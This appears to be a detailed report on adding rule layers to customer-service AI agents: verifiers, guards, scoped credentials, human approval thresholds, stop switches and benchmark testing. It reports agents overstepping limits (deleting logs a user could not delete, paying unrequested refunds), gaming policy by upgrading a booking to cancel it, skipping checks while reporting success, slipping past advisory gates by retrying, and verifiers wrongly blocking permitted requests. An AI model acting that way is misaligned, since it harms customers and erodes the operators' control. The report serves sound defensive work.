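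Some required steps also come after the last change. Telecom agents must check that a bill's status has become "paid" before telling the customer it has been paid. A verifier that runs before the payment can't check whether the agent will do this afterwards. And if the customer fixes the fault on their own phone, the agent may make no mutating call, in which case the verifier never runs.

Kang and colleagues state formally that a verifier can keep a procedure valid only if it runs before every action that could be the first to depart from it. Checking mutating calls alone is enough only if the first departure would always be a mutating call. Even then, the verifier must judge correctly and be able to stop the action.

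Errors tend to start early in long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The typical fault appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and none of the tasks came from a customer-service desk, so the percentages may not apply to customer service. Still, an independent reader checking the record partway through a run could find this unused evidence.

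### One telecom case in PolicyGuide

PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues published in August 2026, checks the conversation each time the customer writes. Before launch, a model turns the policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step with a condition for completing it, and arrows lead to the steps that may follow. The telecom graph has 127 nodes.

Each time the customer sends a message, the verifier starts from the stored position of every open request. It moves past the steps that the conversation and tool results show are complete, stops at the first incomplete one, and writes guidance for the agent. Ordinary code stores the new position and a list of mutating tools that the agent may now use, so tracking progress doesn't depend on the model's memory.

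A customer who wants to pay an overdue bill would go through the graph roughly like this:

| The customer writes | First incomplete step | Guidance to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to pay what I owe." | Identify the customer | Ask for a phone number or customer ID. |
| A phone number, and "the bill is overdue" | Confirm the bill's status | Find the account and the bill. If the bill is overdue and no other bill is awaiting payment, state the amount and offer to send a payment request. |
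| "Yes, send it." | Send the request | Call `send_payment_request` for this bill and ask the customer to check their payment requests. |
| "I've accepted it." | Take the payment | Call `make_payment`, look up the bill again, and report success only if its status is "paid". |

In the second row, the customer's statement that the bill is overdue doesn't complete the step, because that fact has to come from the billing system. In the third row, the customer's message is enough, because only the customer can give consent. If the company had suspended the line over this bill, the agent could lift the suspension only after the step in the last row, and would then have to ask the customer to restart the phone.

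The last row also has a gap, because the verifier doesn't run again until the customer's next message. If the agent takes the payment and announces success without the second lookup, nothing can stop it before it has broken the procedure.

PolicyGuide raised GPT-5.4's mean pass^4 across the three service desks from 0.42 to 0.62, with about 70% of the rise coming from telecom:

| Rule layer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
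|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The retail gains could be due to chance, as could PolicyGuide's four-point lead over PolicyGuard in airline. Chance doesn't explain the telecom gain, which has a confidence interval of 32 to 53 points. PolicyGuide also made the agent better at airline tasks that policy permits, with 9 of 26 always right instead of 5, but it was slightly worse than PolicyGuard at refusals (22 of 24, compared with PolicyGuard's 24).

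PolicyGuide also improved the order of steps. On the 40 telecom tasks for which Kang and colleagues checked the order, GPT-5.4 alone got the right result with every required step in the right order in 28 of 160 attempts. It did this in 21 attempts with PolicyGuard and 90 with PolicyGuide. In another 52 attempts with PolicyGuide, it got the right result but skipped a step or did one out of order, which would still be a problem for a company that must prove it followed the procedure.

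This checking is expensive and slow. A telecom conversation needed more than 11 verifier calls, which added $0.56. It took about four minutes, over five times as long as without them. The checks added $0.40 to an airline conversation, compared with $0.01 for PolicyGuard.

A company might do better by giving the agent more time to reason. OpenAI reported 98.9% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, above the 87% the agent averaged with PolicyGuide. However, OpenAI's score comes from a different test set-up and doesn't show that the agent followed the required order. A buyer would want to see PolicyGuide compared with the same agent on a higher reasoning setting, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

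### What the graph and the outside tracker each add

PolicyGuide combines a graph with a verifier that tracks progress from outside the agent. Kang and colleagues tested the parts separately, again with pass^4. The retail and telecom figures come from smaller sets of 40 tasks, so they differ from those above.

| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
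| Graph in the agent's prompt, no tracker | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Tracker with the policy as plain text | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Tracker with the graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Neither part alone raises the telecom score much, but together they add more than 40 points. The difference is clearest on the 19 permitted telecom tasks, where the agent always got 1 right in each of the first three set-ups and 13 right with the full system. This is likely because the tracker needs definite places to store as the customer's position, and plain policy text doesn't provide them.

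When the agent with the graph in its prompt reached the right result in telecom, it had followed every required step 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the full system. But it succeeded much less often, and its successes may have been mostly on easier tasks.

*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that also combines a written workflow with checks on the agent. In its workflow for booking hospital appointments, each step lists the steps that must come before it. The agent can't register an appointment before it has searched for free slots, or announce a result before it has tried to book, even if the patient writes "Just tell me the result of the appointment". Before the model decides, "soft" controllers show it which steps it can't take yet. Afterwards, "hard" controllers reject a step whose requirements are missing. The patient can still change hospitals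 or ask an unrelated question, because the model chooses freely among the steps that remain open.

To compare the systems, Kang and colleagues translated their telecom graph into FlowAgent's format. FlowAgent scored 35% on the 40 telecom tasks, about the same as PolicyGuard's 32.5% and far below PolicyGuide's 67.5%. In this test, FlowAgent's controllers checked only for repeated tool calls and calls made out of order. They could not check whether the agent had asked the right question or whether the customer had followed an instruction. The comparison comes from PolicyGuide's own developers, and PolicyGuide had the advantage of an extra model call at every customer message.

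The graph can also contain mistakes. Kang and colleagues checked theirs by hand against the policy and used software to test whether every node was reachable and every mutating tool had an authorising step. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a similar automatic check for problems such as dead ends, where a case cannot continue. It found structural faults in 5 of 18 workflows, though its developers had planted at least some of those faults. Software can find a dead end without using the policy, but someone who knows the policy has to check for missing steps.

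### How verifiers fail

Kang and colleagues found that PolicyGuard wrongly blocked some calls and wrongly approved others. In one airline case, Sonnet's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a fare difference of $192, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, Gemini's verifier approved a flight that didn't exist on the requested date, and the booking system rejected that call too. Neither call did any harm, but the verifier had accepted the agent's arithmetic and statements without a tool result to support them.

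Gemini's verifier was also as literal as a keyword search in one case. A customer agreed to both the changes and the payment in a reply that began "Yes, I confirm", but the verifier rejected it because it contained more than the word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without a verifier, but in only one with it.

Such errors are common enough to plan for. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models a long record of an agent's work and asked whether the work met one specific requirement. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 did best, with 89.4% accuracy averaged over met and unmet requirements. The human annotators scored 90.5% against the final agreed labels. These records averaged 49,000 tokens, far more than most customer-service chats, so a verifier may do better on a short conversation about a cancellation.

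GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on these tasks and often treated optional conditions as required. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A company should test a verifier for both kinds of error, because the verifier with the best overall score may make the more harmful kind.

Every model that Peng and colleagues tested also lost accuracy on the coding tasks, often by more than ten points, when it had to judge four or five requirements in one call. PolicyGuard's airline checklists have about seven items per tool, and its verifier judges them all in a single call. A builder could check the most important item, such as consent, in a separate call. Asking the same question three to five times and taking the majority answer also helps, but only against random errors. It won't correct a verifier that consistently accepts only the literal word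 "yes" as consent.

When the agent and the verifier are the same model, both may misread a policy in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often share mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. Using a verifier from another company may reduce this overlap, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that only about 21% of errors on coding tasks overlapped among the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, found that automated judges from different vendors, and even of different kinds, tended to fail in the same places.

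These findings are compatible. Suppose two models each err on 13% of cases, roughly the average for the three models in Peng and colleagues' study. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7% of the cases where at least one was wrong. An overlap of 21% is low, but it is three times what chance would produce. A second vendor probably reduces shared errors without eliminating them. Kang and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, so the size of the benefit in customer service is unknown.

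Even so, a verifier can help against manipulation. When customers lied to get forbidden airline changes, PolicyGuard cut their success rate from 20% to 12.5%, and PolicyGuide cut it to 8.7%. Even 8.7% is far too high if customers can keep trying.

### Advisory and binding checks

An advisory check gives the agent an instruction it can ignore, while a binding check blocks the action on every attempt until the requirement is met. PolicyGuard checks every mutating call, so if an agent repeats a blocked call, the call is checked again. PolicyGuide is closer to an advisory system, although it can block a call.

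PolicyGuide's gate blocks the first unauthorised mutating call after a customer's message and reruns the verifier to produce new guidance. The gate then stays open until the customer writes again, so the call goes through if the agent ignores the guidance and repeats it. Kang and colleagues tested this by forcing retries at 13 points in saved conversations. The gate blocked every first attempt and let every second attempt through. It also let the agent switch to a different forbidden tool, and it stayed open when the second verifier call crashed. Only unauthorised transfers to a human remained blocked.

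The test used scripted outputs in place of the agent's own decisions, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often agents use it. An agent can get through without bad intentions, because agents often retry after an error, and ToolGuard's blocks prompted many such retries.

One reason to make a check advisory is that the verifier may be wrong. A binding check would then make the refusal permanent, and the customer who wrote "Yes, I confirm" might never get the change. Advice can also provide much of the benefit. When Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent with customers who strayed from the procedure, it succeeded 57% of the time on their own set of workflows, 56% without the hard controllers and 44% without hard or advisory controllers. On one of the two other sets, though, removing the hard controllers cut the success rate from 17% to 8%.

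A company can choose between advising the agent and enforcing a check based on how much harm a wrong action would do. Advice is usually enough for the order of troubleshooting questions. A payment or cancellation needs a check that runs on every attempt and blocks the call if the verifier fails to respond. To limit the harm from mistaken blocks, the software can send the case to a person after the second or third block on the same action.

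### Combining a guard and a verifier for a cancellation

If records can settle whether a rule is met, a guard should enforce it, even when a verifier also reads the policy. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long policy documents, some agents looked up every fact they needed and then ignored the result, while others skipped a check and acted as if it had passed. A guard cannot skip a check or ignore its result. The paper favours hard controls outside the model, including guards that software compiles from the policy.

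Code should also check running totals. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break policy even though every step passes its own check. For example, an agent might issue three $40 refunds for one order when policy allows $100 in total. A verifier that checks only the latest refund may miss the violation, but a guard in code can add up the refunds in the log.

For an airline cancellation, the work can be divided like this:

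1. The guard checks the reservation and flight records, and blocks the call if the ticket doesn't qualify. If insurance is the only possible ground, it asks the verifier about the reason.
2. The verifier decides whether the customer's stated reason is a health or weather reason that the insurance covers. It can answer "unsure", which sends the case to a person.
3. In a separate call, the verifier decides whether the customer agreed to cancel this reservation after seeing its details, and quotes the message in which they did. Code confirms that the customer really wrote that message and that it came after the summary.
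4. The cancellation runs only if every check that applies has passed. Software then reads the reservation again before the agent reports success.

The quotation in the third step prevents the verifier from inventing a message, but it doesn't prove that the verifier interpreted the message correctly. The false booking time in the first case below and the friend's birthday in the second come from SASY's test set.

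| Case | Guard | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured economy ticket, 13 days old; the customer claims to have booked it this morning | Blocks | Not needed | Refusal |
| Insured economy ticket, two weeks old; the customer wants to attend a friend's birthday | Finds insurance | Reason not covered | Refusal |
| Same ticket; the customer is ill and replies "go for it" to the summary | Finds insurance | Reason covered, consent given | Cancellation |
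| Business ticket; the customer's only "yes" was about another booking | Eligible | No consent to this cancellation | The agent shows the details and asks |
| Insured economy ticket, two weeks old; the customer describes an unusual medical problem | Finds insurance | Unsure about the reason | A person decides |

This arrangement limits the damage if the verifier makes a wrong judgement. It can accept a cancellation reason that the customer's insurance doesn't cover, or mistake a question for consent, but it can't make an uninsured economy ticket bought two weeks ago eligible for cancellation. If the airline's app also has a button for confirming a cancellation, the third step is needed only for customers on the phone or in a plain text chat.

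## Limiting access, placing human approvals and planning recovery

Guards and verifiers can check only the calls that pass through them. An agent that finds a stray token, as PocketOS's did, can bypass them. A company therefore also needs limits that hold whatever the agent tries to do, and a way to undo the mistakes those limits don't prevent.

### Identities, credentials and caps

Each agent should have its own identity. If an agent logs in with an employee's account, it has all of that employee's access, and no one can tell from the logs which of the two acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber-security agencies, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing access to any agent that isn't on a register. The company can then switch off one agent without locking out its staff.

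The agent's credentials should cover only the current job. When a customer logs in, for example, an airline could issue a credential that lets the agent read and cancel only that customer's reservations and expires after 30 minutes. If someone persuades the agent to try opening another customer's booking, the booking system returns an error. Ordinary software should attach the credential to each call, so that the model never receives it and can't use it elsewhere.

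When an agent acts on a user's request, the system should allow only what both the agent and the user are permitted to do. In one scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates can write to the whole file system. A user asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs, even though the user isn't permitted to delete them.

Caps limit total damage. If an agent can refund at most $200 per call and $5,000 a day, an attacker who controls everything it writes can take at most $5,000 a day through refunds. The software must add each refund to the day's total before it sends the money. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous $200 refunds against the same total of $4,800 and send both, bringing the total to $5,200. Actions with no dollar amount need a cap on volume, such as 40 cancellations an hour if the busiest hour normally has 25.

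Test and live systems should be separate and use different credentials. A company can check the credentials by searching its test machines for passwords and tokens and trying each one on the live system, where none should work.

### Tools grouped by role

A company can also keep an agent away from tools it doesn't need. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on a simulated support desk with 15 tools. In one set-up, the agent could use every tool from the start. In another, it saw a short list of roles, such as Tier 1 Support, and had to load a role before a server would run that role's tools. The list contained only the roles permitted for that conversation. Six models attempted each of these tasks ten times:

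| Task | All tools available | Tools grouped by role |
|---|---|---|
| A user claims a manager's verbal approval to delete accounts | A destructive call ran in 23 of 60 attempts | None ran |
| A user demands a $1,200 refund; the limit is $500 | A refund ran in 54 of 60 attempts | None above $500, but nine unrequested $500 refunds |
| Four ordinary support tasks | 229 of 240 attempts passed | 198 of 240 passed |

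The cap limited the loss from the nine refunds but didn't stop the agent from paying them. The agent should have passed the request to a person, but two of the models paid out the most the server would allow. Preventing those payments would take a further rule, such as requiring a manager's recorded approval.

In another test, a refund was allowed only after the customer had declined two other offers. With all tools available, agents issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 attempts. A guard that enforced the order of steps reduced this to zero, whether or not tools were grouped by role. This grouping therefore adds little when a guard already enforces the rule. It helps most with tools the agent should never use in that conversation.

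The drop on ordinary tasks came mostly from Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to load the right role. The other four models passed 157 of 160 attempts with roles and 159 without. A company that already knows what a conversation is about could avoid the problem by having software load the role before the model starts.

Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells this system, and they tested a simulation of it. The zero results follow from the server's code, so the more useful numbers are how often models tried something forbidden and how much ordinary work suffered.

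### Authorization before each call

*Before the Tool Call* describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. An example passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and 60 calls a minute. Before every tool call, software outside the model checks that the passport is active and lists the action, and that the values are within the limits. If the checking service is down, the call doesn't run. Each decision leaves a signed record. A check takes a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting time on the customer's network.

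The developer tested it in a public contest, with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. With a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. With the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so no transfer could have gone through. The contest therefore couldn't measure how often a usable policy would block legitimate payments. The permissive-policy result is more informative because it shows that the model alone stopped only about a quarter of attempts, although these attackers chose to take part and were probably more persistent than most customers.

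The published version also checks each call separately, so a series of small transfers can add up to a forbidden total. The specification includes a response that sends a call to a person, but the software doesn't implement it yet.

### When to ask a person

Code should determine when an action needs approval, because a model may identify a risk and still not request approval, as happened once in the Governed APA test. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance likewise assigns this decision to the system's designers or operators, not the agent.

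A short function can combine the three main criteria:

```python
def needs_approval(action, customer):
    if action.kind in LEGAL_EFFECT:        # e.g. refusing a loan
        return True
    if action.kind in CANNOT_BE_UNDONE:    # e.g. erasing an account
        return True
    recent = refunds_last_30_days(customer)
    return recent + action.amount > 200    # dollars
```

The policy's owner writes the two lists. The agent can't skip a review that the code requires, but it can ask for additional ones. The last two lines count earlier refunds, so a customer can't avoid review by asking for $150 twice.

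Refusals need special care because an agent can refuse a customer without calling any tool. If a person must approve loan refusals, the agent must submit every loan decision through a tool such as `record_decision`, and only the software behind that tool should send the decision letter.

An approval should cover one exact call. If a supervisor approves a $250 refund and the agent then submits one for $520, the code should treat it as a new request. The reviewer also needs to see the order and payment records, since the agent's summary may repeat the mistake the review is supposed to catch.

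### Setting a refund threshold

Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month. A review takes four minutes, which costs $2.67 at $40 an hour. The agent wrongly pays 2% of refunds, the retailer loses the full amount of each wrong refund, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but a company can replace them with its own.

| Refund | Requests a month | Average amount | Reviewer hours | Cost of review | Loss prevented |
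|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 7,000 | $25 | 467 | $18,667 | $2,800 |
| $50 to $200 | 2,200 | $100 | 147 | $5,867 | $3,520 |
| $200 to $1,000 | 700 | $400 | 47 | $1,867 | $4,480 |
| Over $1,000 | 100 | $2,000 | 7 | $267 | $3,200 |

Review pays for itself only in the last two rows. The break-even amount is:

cost of one review / (error rate × share of errors caught) = $2.67 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $167

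A threshold of $200 is therefore reasonable. It produces 800 reviews a month, which take about two and a half hours each working day. If a faulty product tripled the number of requests, reviews would take more than seven hours a day. The software should then let requests wait in the queue, because approving them automatically would remove the check when errors are likely to rise.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally common at every refund size, but once customers learn about the limit, some will ask for $199. Reviewing a random sample of smaller refunds would reveal this.

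### Do reviewers approve by habit?

A common objection to human approval is that reviewers soon stop reading requests and just click "approve". In the example, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. If this habit cut the share of errors caught from 80% to 20%, the break-even amount would rise from $167 to $667, and reviewing refunds between $200 and $1,000 would cost more than it saved.

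Data on people who approve agents' actions are hard to find, but there is good evidence from medicine that people defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Comparing a refund with an order record is easier than reading a mammogram, so refund reviewers may do better, but I wouldn't assume they will.

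A company can measure how often reviewers catch bad requests by planting some that they should reject, while software blocks payment on any they approve. If reviewers stop 24 of 30, they catch 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 61% to 92%. If they catch too few, the company can send them fewer requests or have them record their own decision before they see the agent's.

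### Utah's acne pilot: loosening review in stages

At launch, a company doesn't yet know its agent's error rate with real customers, so it can review all of the agent's work at first and less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions, which normally require a licensed professional. On October 5, 2026, it began a one-year pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI system prescribe for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their face, and the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Nolla Health's clinicians handle requests for other medications, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports.

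The pilot has three stages of review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review prescriptions after the system issues them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave KSL a slightly different figure for the second stage, roughly the next 500 patients.

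The short list makes the later stages defensible. By the time a physician reviews a prescription in the second stage, the patient may already be using the cream. That is tolerable for a mild skin treatment, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

A trial with so few patients can easily miss rare errors. If the system made no mistakes with the first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Fadul says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps to the extent that those cases resemble real patients.

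An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The consumer group Public Citizen objected that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026).

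The objection is right about the limits of sampling. If 1,000 renewals include five serious errors, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can show over time that an error rate is rising, but it won't protect most of the patients affected. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), points out that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician and that patients can always ask for a physician. The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds if the AI itself has to recognize those cases. A list of permitted drugs doesn't have this weakness, because code can enforce it.

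A company that copies the staged approach should also decide in advance what would make it return to an earlier stage. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends reducing an agent's autonomy in response to failures. The retailer, for example, might return to full review if it finds two wrong refunds in a weekly sample of 50.

### Undoing mistakes

Some errors will get through, so designers should prefer reversible actions. A company can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, whereas it may never recover a refund sent to a card. When an agent deletes a customer record, the system can hide the record for 30 days before erasing it.

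If an action can't be reversed, delaying it gives someone time to stop it. An airline could hold a cancelled seat for an hour before selling it again, at the risk of losing a late sale. A delay is useful only if someone knows about the pending action, so the system should notify the customer or the owner of the data straight away.

Backups protect against mistakes that nobody notices in time, but only if the agent can't delete them. They belong in a separate account, with credentials that aren't stored on any machine the agent can use, and ideally in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. The time between backups determines how much data the company can lose, so an airline with nightly backups could lose up to a day of bookings. Staff should practise restoring the data. The joint guidance recommends rollback and reversibility but doesn't mention backups.

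Finally, the company needs a stop switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Asking the agent to stop is only another message in its prompt. A working switch does the following:

1. It blocks every call that changes data.
2. It cancels the agent's credentials, in case the agent has another route into the same systems.
3. It freezes delayed actions that haven't run yet.
4. It passes open conversations to staff, with the record of what the agent has already done.

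The record matters because a stop can interrupt a job halfway, for instance after the cancellation but before the refund. If each refund has a unique number, staff can safely resubmit the refund because the payment system will ignore a number it has already processed. Software should also be able to trigger the switch, for example when cancellations reach the hourly cap.

### What law and official guidance require

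CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, released the joint guidance on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends human approval before high-impact actions, warns against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the last recommendation excludes many of the uses companies are now building, including loan decisions.

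In Utah's pilot, the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The agreement also requires Nolla to follow its safety protocol, which Nolla can change only with the written agreement of all the parties.

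California passed a law in September 2026 on customers' access to a human. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). During business hours, they must let customers ask for a person and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, allowed only an hour for the appointment. They also can't present a chatbot as human. Penalties reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can bring a case. Like most California laws passed in 2026, it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

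The law guarantees contact with a person, but it doesn't require that person to have the power to reverse the agent's decision. A company could comply by providing staff who only repeat what the chatbot wrote. That would do little for customers, or for the company if the agent had made a mistake.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but not an ordinary refund or booking agent. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions the risk that they will rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,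 training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

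## Testing the rule layer before and after launch

A test of a rule layer has to measure how many forbidden actions it stops and how many permitted ones it stops by mistake. Without the second number, a layer that blocks everything gets a perfect score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. GPT-4o scored lower in the first tests, at 35%.

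### Refusal tasks and permitted tasks

A company should build one set of tasks that the agent should refuse and another that it is permitted to do, because an agent that refuses both complying and violating customers is not applying the rule. The company can start with the complying and violating examples that the policy's owner approved for each rule, then add real requests for variety.

The tester then runs every task at least four times with the rule layer and four times without it, keeping the model, its settings and the simulated customer the same. The report should give the average success rate and pass^4 for each set. The tester needs the runs without the layer to distinguish refusals the layer added from those the model would have made anyway.

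Testers should settle what counts as a refusal task before they see any results. Kang and colleagues divided the same 114 telecom tasks differently in their two papers. Unguarded GPT-5.4 got 22 of the 114 right every time in both, but the breakdowns point in opposite directions:

| | Refusal tasks always right | Permitted tasks always right |
|---|---|---|
| *POLICYGUARD* | 8 of 88 | 14 of 26 |
| *POLICYGUIDE* | 19 of 43 | 3 of 71 |

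On the first count, the agent mainly needs stricter checks. On the second, it mainly needs help with completing permitted work.

A block on a permitted task is wrongful only if the call already met every condition. If it didn't, the agent may have skipped a step that it can still complete. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked conversations to count the wrongful blocks.

### The arithmetic of wrongful blocks

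Suppose an airline gets 10,000 requests, of which 4% break policy. Its guard catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break policy | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Permitted requests | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 860 | 9,140 | 10,000 |

More than half of the blocks (56%) hit customers who were entitled to what they asked for. The same guard would look much better on a test with 100 refusal tasks and 100 permitted ones. There it would make 95 correct blocks and 5 wrongful ones. To predict what will happen in service, a company has to combine the test results with its own share of forbidden requests:

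share of blocks that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the share of requests that break policy, c is the share of those that the guard catches, and w is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly stops.

If each wrongful block costs the airline $10 in staff time and lost goodwill, the 480 blocks cost $4,800. The guard then pays for itself if the average forbidden action would have cost more than $12.63 ($4,800 / 380). But this assumes the agent would have carried out all 400 forbidden requests. If the model already refuses 90% of them, only 40 reach the guard, which stops 38. If the guard still wrongly blocks 480 requests, the break-even cost rises to $126 ($4,800 / 38), so the guard may no longer pay for itself once the model improves.

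The airline can reduce wrongful blocks without removing the guard. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% would leave 96 wrongful blocks. Counting them by rule shows which rule to fix first, since one badly written rule may cause most of them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If 300 independent trials produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is still about 1%. At that rate, p, the chance of seeing no violations, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, is 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates the bound. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. A single violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

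Repeating a task tests the same situation again, so it isn't an independent trial of the whole policy. With Kang and colleagues' verifier, agents refused correctly in all four attempts at each of the 24 airline refusal tasks. Those 96 attempts covered only 24 situations. Even if these were a random sample of the situations an airline faces, the agent could still fail at least sometimes in up to about 12% of all such situations.

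A program can test guards on thousands of invented bookings in seconds, because guards are ordinary code. Trials with full conversations take more time and computing, so it is better to reserve them for the parts that depend on a model, such as judging consent.

### Near misses

In a near miss, the agent reaches the right outcome but skips a required check. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's appointment assistant that charges members less. When a patient mentioned being a Gold member, virtually every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership. The price is correct as long as the patient is telling the truth, so a test that checks only the result would pass the agent.

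Rabinovich and colleagues find near misses by replaying guard code over the logs of finished conversations:

1. A program finds each call that changed data.
2. It runs the guard for that tool with the same values.
3. When the guard looks up a fact, the program searches the earlier part of the conversation for the same lookup, or for another one that returned the same fact.
4. If it finds neither, it records a near miss.

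They applied this to six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the conversations that changed data, or 4% to 8.5% of all conversations. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it. Some also sent refunds to the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's profile.

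Violation rates depend on what the tester counts. Kang and colleagues counted single calls rather than conversations and found that GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 34% of the changes it made on permitted tasks.

A company should check the detector before relying on it. In Rabinovich and colleagues' study, search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 exactly matched one researcher's labels on about 400 conversations. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Neither version can find a skipped check if the guard also omits that check, and the method does not cover customer confirmation.

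Reading logs can also turn up questions that the policy's owner has never answered. In one run in *Soteria*, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, because business bookings always qualify for cancellation. It didn't check whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave the run full credit. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark's designers probably hadn't ruled it out, since the final database matched the one they expected. An airline should decide whether to allow upgrades for this purpose before a customer tries it.

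### Faults in the tests

When an agent fails a test, the test may be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 agents on the original airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The expected answer conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and there were database or grading errors in eight.

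Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent passed all five trials on about 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones, so agents almost never passed a faulty task consistently.

Some of these faults penalise a good rule layer. In five of the tasks, the expected answer includes cancelling a booking that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. A correct guard would block the cancellation, and the agent would fail the task. Anyone who compares guards on the original tasks should remove these five tasks first.

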